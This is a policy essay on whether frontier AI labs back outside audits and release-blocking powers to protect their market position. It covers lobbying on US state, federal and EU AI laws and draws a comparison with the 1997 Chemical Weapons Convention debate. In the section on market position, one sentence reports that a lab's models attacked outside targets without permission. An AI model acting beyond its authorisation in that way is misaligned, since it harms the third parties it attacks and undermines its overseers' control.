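An inspection rule can hold back a foreign rival only if it applies to that rival. A government can make it apply by requiring inspection as a condition of selling in its market. The European AI Act already applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

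The United States has used access to its markets to get inspectors into China before. For years Beijing refused to let the American audit oversight board inspect the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued for three years in a row. China let the inspectors examine the audit files in 2022. It would probably guard its AI labs more closely than its accounting firms, since the labs' work has military uses, but the episode shows that threatening market access can get Beijing to accept inspection when Chinese companies have enough to lose.

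How much an American lab would gain depends on how much it sells abroad. Suppose there are two markets of equal size, each like the one in the example. Inspection adds 2 to the domestic firm's unit cost in both markets, because the firm sells the same inspected model in each. Inspection adds 10 to the foreign firm's unit cost, but only on sales in the domestic firm's home market. The domestic firm then earns 1,024 at home and about 822 abroad, for a total of 1,846, slightly more than the 1,800 it earned before. If the foreign market were more than about 1.6 times as large as the home market, the domestic firm would lose overall.

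The domestic firm does far better if the foreign firm refuses inspection and withdraws. It is then alone in its home market, where the price rises from 40 to 56 and it earns 1,936. A lab that wanted protection would therefore favour terms that a Chinese company could not accept, such as giving American inspectors free access to the company's training methods. If the lab wanted safe models instead, it would look for terms that the company could accept, perhaps tests of the finished model by a neutral body.

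Market restrictions are much less effective against the dangers of open-weight models. A government can forbid American cloud companies to host an uninspected model and American banks to use it, but an attacker can still download it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Market restrictions on open models could thus protect the closed labs' sales while doing little for public safety. This is the best argument that critics of regulatory capture have, and Amodei accepts its main premise.

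### Would a treaty freeze the ranking?

Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government participating. A treaty could achieve this, and it could also use market access as leverage, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The objection is that a treaty agreed while American labs are ahead would keep them ahead.

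Whether inspection could keep open-weight and foreign developers behind the leader depends on what the treaty limits. If it only required everyone to take the same tests, followers could still catch up. If it capped how capable models could be, followers would catch up once they reached the cap. If it slowed every developer by the same proportion, the order would stay roughly the same, with the leader still in front.

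Amodei's waiting period favours followers, so it would narrow the gap between them and the leaders if it applied worldwide. But he also wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and he argues that without American chips China cannot build more powerful models than the United States. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States and use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He therefore openly aims to keep China out of first place for security reasons, though American labs would also profit.

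China would judge the whole package, including the chip controls. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. That threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing would prevent the throttling. If the threat is to restrict chip exports, the United States would have to be willing to relax controls, or at least not tighten them, once China agreed, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the controls whether or not China signs.

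Earlier arms treaties suggest that a country may accept second place for a while. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed, but it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The first SALT agreement, the model for Anthropic's idea of a deal with China, froze land-based missile launchers in 1972 at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the smaller number because it was ahead in bombers and warheads and the freeze was to last only five years. Congress still insisted that the next treaty set equal limits. China might likewise accept an AI agreement that expired soon or gave it something valuable in return, though either condition would weaken the protection the agreement gave American companies.

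So far Beijing has shown little interest. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer says this probably reflects the current rivalry and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also warns that the science of verification is young, so neither government could yet be confident of catching the other cheating. The Center for American Progress argues that a deal would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. That is plausible for the decision to sign, but each side would still need a way to check the other's compliance.

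China might restrict its open-weight developers for its own reasons. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals, although some observers took the speech as a commitment to open releases. If the government restricted open releases, the American labs would lose some of their cheapest competitors without having lobbied for it.

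## What the companies have lobbied for and against since 2023

The American labs have lobbied on most of the important AI bills in the United States and Europe, and their record is a test of whether they support inspection to raise their rivals' costs. An established company that wanted inspection as a barrier to competitors should support costly outside checks when a legislature can impose them, and should resist exemptions for small firms. Between 2023 and 2025 the largest companies mostly called for oversight in general terms while opposing or softening bills that required it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to back compulsory audits, but with exemptions for small firms.

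### Licences for models and data centres

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards and could withdraw a licence, and independent experts would audit the developers. He said the rules should not hold back startups or open-source projects. Six days later, he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect any developer above a certain threshold. They wanted no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" below it.

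Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, published its own plan the same month. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise it, a new regulator would license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres that trained them. Companies running critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" for cutting off a system that misbehaved. Outside testing would be part of licensing rather than a separate audit. Like other site checks, licensing data centres would probably have burdened small cloud companies more than Microsoft, which already owned many large ones.

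Critics noticed this kind of advantage at once. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, warned the senators about rules so burdensome that only large companies could meet them. That autumn Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused leading labs of using fear of AI to win restrictions on open models. Such restrictions could have hurt both men's interests, since Ng invested in startups and Meta published its models' weights.

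The incumbents disagreed with one another even then. IBM told the same Senate hearing that existing agencies should regulate AI, and Google made much the same argument to the Commerce Department a month later.

No licensing bill came to a vote, so Altman and Microsoft lost nothing by asking for one. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had more serious competitors, including DeepSeek and xAI, so a licence would have been more useful to it as a barrier than in 2023. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, explains such reversals more simply, saying that the companies' enthusiasm for rules faded once political power shifted towards deregulation. This behaviour fits a company that asks for mild rules when it fears strict ones, since a company that wanted a barrier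 would have kept asking.

### The European AI Act

Eight days after his 2023 testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat two days later. In June, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time*, from documents the European Commission had released, that OpenAI had been lobbying to soften the Act since 2022. European legislators were considering whether to class general-purpose models as "high-risk", which would have required risk management, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, and that the requirements should apply to companies that used it for risky purposes. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments.

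This lobbying was self-interested, but it would not have raised other developers' costs. Sparing general-purpose models would also have spared OpenAI's smaller competitors and moved the burden to all the developers' customers. Late in 2023, the startups Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany also lobbied against binding rules for such models, and the French, German and Italian governments adopted their position.

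The final Act makes developers of the most powerful models test them, and lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It does not require regular outside audits. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models unless a similar model has already proved safe or no qualified evaluator is available. When the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluator requirement, and Meta refused to sign. If the code mainly protects incumbents, it is hard to explain why Mistral, a French startup, accepted it while Meta, one of the world's richest companies, refused.

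### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first American bill to seriously test the labs' stated positions. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The cost threshold left out nearly all startups, and legislators later exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model.

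OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in a letter of August 21, 2024, that the federal government should deal with national security risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta was particularly worried about open-weight developers being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Microsoft left the public argument mostly to trade associations. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was just over a year old, supported the bill. Most of the startup world opposed it, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it.

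Anthropic took a position in between. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than police their precautions in advance. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, adding "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute calls this waffling.

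The amendments that Anthropic requested in 2024 are more revealing than the lukewarm endorsement. The company asked for more emphasis on liability and less on the detailed duties that cost small firms most. This is at odds with the view of the columnist Erickson, who suspects that Anthropic prefers audits to liability because audits are cheaper for a large firm. Anthropic may just have wanted less interference, but it was not asking for the more costly rules.

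OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to interpret because the bill exempted small rivals. A company that wanted regulation to hold those rivals back might have opposed the bill while hoping for a broader one. But OpenAI did not ask for broader coverage. It argued that California should leave the subject to the federal government, though no comparable bill was close to passing in Congress.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. If he was right about the danger, a better bill would have covered smaller models too, which would have burdened startups more.

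### Three state laws

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, before the final vote but after legislators had removed the audit requirement. The endorsement therefore shows that Anthropic would accept publication requirements, but not whether it would accept audits. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill. OpenAI took no clear side, but in August it asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European code or agreed to federal testing as complying with California's rules.

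OpenAI now describes its stance on SB 53 in more supportive terms. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists the bill among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, also sent the August 2025 letter.

The thresholds are better evidence about exclusion than the endorsements are. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed applying transparency rules to developers with revenue of around $100 million, or with about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. California settled on revenue of $500 million. Anthropic then used $500 million in its federal proposal of June 2026, counting only revenue from AI, and kept an alternative test of $1 billion in research spending. A firm with $300 million in revenue and a modest research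 budget would have been covered by the first proposal but not the second. Such a firm might soon compete with Anthropic, so an incumbent trying to exclude rivals would have fought to keep it covered. Anthropic may simply have copied California's figure, but if it wanted to exclude rivals, it gave up a valuable means of doing so.

The spending test, by contrast, could cover a rich lab with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. Both a worried regulator and a nervous competitor would want that lab inspected.

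Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, saying its large fines for minor violations would be a risk for smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Big companies often invoke small ones when they dislike a rule, so Clark's remark is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect them, but it is still the opposite of what the barrier theory predicts.

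New York's Act probably lost its audit requirement before it became law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The Springfield Business Journal instead reports that New York requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. That is less likely, because Skadden describes Illinois as the first state to make frontier developers hire independent auditors.

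That Illinois law, SB 315, is the best test so far, because the audit clause survived and the companies had to take a position on it. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The law covers firms with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, Capitol News Illinois reported. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. The NYU centre describes a fierce campaign by the technology lobby that only Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of.

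Legislators amended the Illinois bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to the Daily Herald. The amendments specified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors should protect proprietary information. Legislators also ruled out private lawsuits and delayed the audits until a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Strict qualifications could make auditors scarcer and more expensive, but they also keep out incompetent ones. The Herald does not report which amendment Anthropic wanted.

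Two frontier labs have backed a binding audit that much of their industry fought. The barrier theory predicts this, but it also predicts that they would want an expensive audit and oppose the exemption. An audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own promises is fairly cheap, and the exemption leaves the heaviest burden on the very few firms just above the $500 million threshold.

OpenAI has also tried to limit what future state laws require. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urges other states to copy published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warns that additions would lead to "policy creep" and divert money from safety work, especially at startups. If every state followed his advice, no state would require more than Illinois does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state legislation has largely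 been limited in this way already, since the strictest bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up state systems for approving AI evaluators and registering auditors. Lehane admits that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four, and says it changed its mind because of a jump in its models' abilities. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed the two auditing bills on the day OpenAI announced its support. An endorsement that late has almost no effect on whether a bill becomes law, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done in June.

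### One national rulebook

The large companies have put much of their effort into persuading Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from these laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. That spring, Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed the freeze in a *New York Times* essay, described in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

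President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to contest state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

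The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Google and Meta among others, made an economic argument for overriding state AI laws. It estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

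Most incumbents have lobbied for a single national law rather than fifty different state laws. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want a barrier to entry, because fifty different laws would burden small firms most, and an incumbent that wanted to exclude startups should welcome that. Investors in startups also want a single national law, which suggests that both groups are mainly trying to avoid regulation.

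A national law could still be strict, and the House has been working on a bill that would require audits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require outside audits and incident reports, and stop states from adding their own duties in those areas. A supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte preferred its uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".

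Other groups were less enthusiastic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained that the override had no end date and that developers would decide whether to release a dangerous model, although the government could halt it afterwards. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but gave no endorsement.

OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. But OpenAI had asked for yearly audits three months earlier, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A position on an actual bill is better evidence than a company's own proposal, but OpenAI's endorsement is hard to interpret because the bill combined the audits it said it wanted with the override that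 most of the industry wanted.

In November Trahan separated the audits from the override of state laws. Her new outline would make the federal law a minimum and let states keep stronger laws. She has not yet released the full text. If OpenAI continues to support the bill in that form, it will be hard to argue that it accepted the audits only to get the override. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* still favours overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal law exists.

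Anthropic sets a stricter condition. It would accept a federal override of state laws only if the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the specific subjects Congress had dealt with. A company could use such a demanding condition to block any deal it disliked, or to keep Congress from replacing real state laws with a weak federal one.

### Money in the 2026 elections

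Donations cost more than statements. Super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of it came from two networks:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife are also among its largest donors.
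- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million himself. Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit, but on condition that none of the money went to elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports.

Meta had set up super PACs of its own in 2025 to support friendly candidates in state elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

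Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped write the 2023 proposal for an authority that could inspect AI developers. Three years later he was a leading donor to a network that attacked a co-author of the RAISE Act, a law that OpenAI counts among those it supported. His donations are personal and do not bind the company, but they suggest a preference for less regulation, and anyone assessing what OpenAI wants has to weigh them against its policy papers.

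Anthropic's political spending is consistent with its public positions, which makes those positions more credible but doesn't show why the company holds them. A company that expected to profit from strict rules would fund the same candidates as one that feared a catastrophe. The opposing spending fits the barrier theory better in one respect, because investors in startups are fighting the rules hardest, as rivals would if the theory were correct, but Brockman's spending doesn't fit, because he runs an incumbent.

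These sums are too small to show how much the companies value the outcome. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in more than $79 million a day. The advertisements also contain little about inspection. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 campaigns and found one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

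The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent the most there on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who received $4.8 million in support and lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

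### Where five companies stand now

The table compares the five developers' main policy statements. It draws on Pielemeier and colleagues and on OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals. Microsoft's statement is three years old and may no longer describe what the company wants.

| Company | Outside audits | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory review by an independent evaluator, who publishes the findings | Yes, for catastrophic risks, with limits on the agency's discretion |
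| OpenAI | Compulsory every year, plus periodic technical assessments | No. The government must test the most capable models, but the developer decides |
| Google | Yearly, by established audit firms that start from the company's own process | No. The developer certifies its own model |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testing as part of a licence | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | Not mentioned | No. Meta rejects review before release |

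Anthropic and OpenAI differ fairly little on audits. OpenAI wants the government to certify outside assessors and wants common standards so that one audit can satisfy several jurisdictions, which would save money for every developer that has to comply. Both companies say startups should be exempt from the duties. Lehane, in his September essay, proposes limiting them to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems and warns against "entrenching incumbents".

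The two companies differ more on what should follow a bad result. OpenAI wants the federal testing centre to evaluate models and recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments". If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so an understaffed centre would not delay any release, however dangerous the model. The Institute for Security and Technology considers Anthropic's position sharply different because it would let the government stop or reverse a release.

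Anthropic's version is less drastic than that sounds. It gives legislators several options and suggests they could begin with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to go to court for a remedy. It could not block a model just because its own staff thought the model was too dangerous.

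Still, a power to block releases would threaten the company with the most capable model more than any other seller of closed models, and companies with larger sales would lose more revenue from a blocked release. Only open-weight developers might suffer more, for the reasons already given. If Anthropic wanted to burden ordinary startups, audits alone would have done so with much less risk to the company.

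Google and Meta have taken fewer public positions on individual bills, but that doesn't mean they are neutral. Both belong to TechNet, which fought the Illinois audit requirement, and to the CCIA, which fights state laws one at a time. Members can oppose a bill through these trade groups without taking a public position themselves. In 2026 the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

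### Does market position explain the pattern?

The simplest version of the charge is that whoever leads the market wants the strictest inspection. In 2026 this looks roughly right. Anthropic leads and asks for the strictest inspection, OpenAI is close behind but would not go as far as blocking releases, and Meta trails, rejects blocking, and either rejects audits or never mentions them. In 2024 the pattern was nearly the reverse. OpenAI was ahead and opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, which was behind, gave the bill qualified support and Musk's young company, xAI, backed it.

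Company size doesn't explain the lobbying any better. A fixed cost burdens the richest companies least, so Google, Microsoft and Meta should want expensive inspection most if they supported inspection to raise rivals' costs. But Google has asked for light inspection and Meta for none, and lobbyists for all three reportedly sought a ten-year freeze on state regulation. Of the three companies' proposals, only Microsoft's licensing plan fits the prediction, and Microsoft does not seem to have pushed it hard since 2023.

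What a company sells explains somewhat more of its lobbying. Meta has published the weights of many models, so it could not meet a duty to control what users do with them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, some of which may pay extra for a model that outsiders have examined. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models, and the two disagree about blocking releases, state law and, judging by donations from OpenAI's president, who should sit in Congress.

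Anthropic has favored stricter rules than OpenAI since at least 2024, both as a follower and as a leader. The beliefs of the people who run it explain this more easily than its market position does. But its demands grew as it rose, which is consistent with both Amodei's stated reason (the abilities of Mythos) and the cynical view that Anthropic now had a lead to protect.

OpenAI moved towards compulsory audits over the same months, while it was losing first place, so having a lead cannot fully explain both companies' behaviour. Their models had become much better at hacking, and OpenAI's had attacked outside targets without permission. Those events gave sincere people a reason to change their minds. They also made strict laws more likely, which gave companies a reason to support audits as inexpensive protection against those laws.

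## The same dispute over the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997

Large companies have supported inspection of their own industry before. In April 1997 the US Senate was deciding whether to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that sends international inspectors into private chemical plants. The main trade association of the big American chemical companies had backed it for more than a decade. Opponents argued that small companies, unlike big ones, could not cope with inspectors, and Miller now makes a similar argument about AI.

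### What the treaty requires of chemical companies

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It covers civilian factories as well as arsenals because many weapon ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can convert it to mustard agent in one step, according to *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing from the Senate's Republican Policy Committee.

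The treaty puts the most worrying chemicals on three lists, called schedules. A fourth group, discrete organic chemicals, covers nearly every other carbon-based chemical. A company must declare its activities only above a set yearly amount. The table gives the main thresholds and the number of American facilities or companies that Joe Biden expected each to cover. Biden was then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was handling the treaty, and his figures are in its hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The 100-gram threshold comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999), a Commerce Department study of how the rules would affect small firms.

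| Chemicals | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Expected number in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | 100 grams | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | 1 tonne for most | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | 30 tonnes | About 100 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

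Companies that only buy and use chemicals from the last two groups have no duties. Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics and explosives are exempt too.

In routine inspections, inspectors check that a company's declarations are true. They may interview staff, read records, photograph equipment and take samples. Producers in the last two groups could together receive no more than 20 routine inspections a year in the United States. Any member government that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection at any site, and stopping it would require three-quarters of the treaty organisation's 41-member council to vote against it.

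### The argument about small firms

Donald Rumsfeld, a former Secretary of Defense who had also run a large drug company, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on April 8. His main objections were military. He thought nobody could verify the ban, and Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea had not signed it. But he also said that big companies had the money and the Washington representatives to deal with bureaucracies, and that this ability served as "sort of a barrier to entry" to smaller ones. He was not surprised that large companies were unconcerned about the treaty.

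Rumsfeld's argument explains why a big company might tolerate inspection, but not why it would campaign for it, and he did not accuse those companies of wanting a barrier to entry. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma went further, telling the Senate that "maybe it would be to their advantage" to have strict requirements that small companies would find harder to meet (Congressional Record, 1997). The publisher Steve Forbes also warned of a barrier to entry, but he thought the large companies were acting from "the most honorable of motives".

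Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, questioned whom the industry's lobbyists represented. He said the Chemical Manufacturers Association had 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000, many of which had never heard of it. Fred Webber, the association's president, replied that a third of his members had sales below $100 million. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention added, in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, that the members owned more than 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals. Both Helms and the working group could have been right, since a small minority of firms can make most of an industry's output.

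Two smaller manufacturers testified on April 15. Wayne Spears, whose California company made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, had planned to add half a million square feet of factory space and at least 200 jobs, but would not go ahead until he knew what the treaty would require of him. He also feared that inspectors would learn how his factories worked. Biden said later in the hearing that Spears would not face inspection at all. He was right about routine inspections, though in theory a government could request a challenge inspection anywhere. Spears's testimony still suggests that the treaty could impose a cost on firms it didn't cover, because a firm may put off investing over a rule that turns out not to apply to it.

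The treaty did cover Dixie Chemical, a Houston firm with about 200 employees that made discrete organic chemicals. Ralph Johnson, one of its vice presidents, called the paperwork "not unduly burdensome" and guessed that an inspection might cost up to $50,000. He worried much more about trade secrets. He explained that a big producer of a common chemical such as ethylene can license its process from an engineering company, and competes on scale, location and the cost of raw materials. Dixie made small batches by methods it had developed itself. An inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients, and Dixie could never make them secret again.

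Johnson's argument is stronger than Rumsfeld's because it would hold even if Dixie had an excellent compliance department. It also had some experimental support. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described trial inspections in which analysts identified key ingredients of classified rocket propellants from soil and water collected outside the buildings. At one ordinary chemical plant, similar samples revealed the product and some details of how the plant made it. But the witnesses mostly feared that foreign competitors would get the stolen secrets. The large American companies had no obvious way to profit from Dixie's loss.

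Congress's own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, had examined these questions in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The report suggested that inspections might add only marginally to industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods. But it supported the critics on the relative burden, predicting that reporting would be "proportionately more onerous for smaller companies".

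### The reply

The White House group estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies. Some 1,800 of them would only have to tick a box showing the range of their production, without naming the chemicals. About 140 would probably face routine inspections and fuller reporting, and a large proportion of those belonged to Webber's association. If that was right, the companies asking for the treaty would bear most of its burden, which makes it less likely that they supported it to raise their rivals' costs.

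Helms distrusted these numbers. The official estimate had fallen from more than 11,200 facilities in 1993 to 6,300, then 3,000, then 2,000, and only 668 facilities had confirmed they would have duties. The administration explained that many companies turned out to be below the thresholds and that new exemptions would remove whole industries. Its supporters also counted different things. The White House wrote of 2,000 companies, while William Reinsch of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration spoke of 2,000 plant sites. One company can own several plants, so the number of companies may have been even lower.

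Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, objected that the time needed to fill in the form was a misleading measure of the burden. The form might take two and a half hours, but a manufacturer might need hundreds of hours to find out which chemicals it had to declare, and could be fined up to $50,000 for getting it wrong. In company estimates that Helms quoted, two small producers of discrete organic chemicals expected to spend $1,500 to $2,000 on reporting, and a large diversified company expected to spend up to $250,000. So this paperwork was not really a fixed cost, because a company with more plants and products has more to declare. If the large company's sales were also more than a hundred times those of the small producers, its reporting costs were about the same share of sales.

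Supporters could also point to small firms on their own side. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses, wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty, as did trade bodies for drug and biotechnology companies. The National Federation of Independent Business denied reports that it opposed the treaty, and the White House group's *Business backs the CWC* quotes one of the federation's vice presidents as saying "our members are not going to be impacted". Kearns pointed out that the federation's members were mostly businesses like luncheonettes and insurance agencies, which the treaty obviously wouldn't affect. He was right, and the small chemical makers' support is much better evidence than the federation's statement.

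Even so, an association can support a treaty that worries some of its members. The chief executive of Sterling Chemicals wrote to Helms that preparing for and managing one inspection would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000, and that he could not accept giving foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to the company's methods. At about the same time, another senior figure at Sterling signed a letter from the manufacturers' association urging the Senate to ratify the treaty.

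### Why the large companies supported it

The large companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty that was unrelated to small competitors. The treaty was going to take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States joined, and three years later its members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. If the Senate refused to ratify, American companies would no longer be able to trade those chemicals with member countries. The Department of Commerce (1999) later wrote the ban on trade with non-members into American rules, effective after April 28, 2000.

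The White House group, citing the manufacturers' association, said this put $600 million of yearly sales at risk. Webber had to correct the figure at the hearing because it included imports as well as exports. RPC noted that the association's upper estimate for exports was $227 million, or 0.38% of the industry's total. Helms added that one pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of those exports and went largely to countries that had not ratified. If so, joining the convention could eventually have ended those sales instead of saving them, because members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members.

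Even the smaller sum, $227 million in exports, was large compared with the expected cost of complying with the treaty. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration estimated that an inspection would cost each site $54,172. At 40 inspections a year, that came to about $2.2 million, plus roughly $0.4 million for the first year's paperwork. If only half of the exports were at risk and companies made a 10% profit on them, the industry stood to lose about $11 million a year, more than four times the cost of complying. By Sterling's estimate of $200,000 to $300,000 per inspection, however, 40 inspections would cost $8 million to $12 million, about as much as the lost profit. But Webber also feared wider trade barriers. Germany had already announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members, and the American industry exported about $60 billion a year.

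A barrier to small competitors would have been worth very little by comparison. Declarations and inspections do not make each extra tonne more expensive to produce, so they could help the large companies only by driving rivals out, as in Hviid and Olczak's analysis. There were at most 20 inspections a year among some 1,900 companies in the last two groups, so a firm like Dixie had about a 1% chance of being inspected in any year. At the government's price per inspection, its average expense would be less than $600 a year. Even at $500,000 per inspection, the top of the range Kearns gave, the average would be about $5,300 a year, which would cause few firms that make 200 tonnes of chemicals a year to close.

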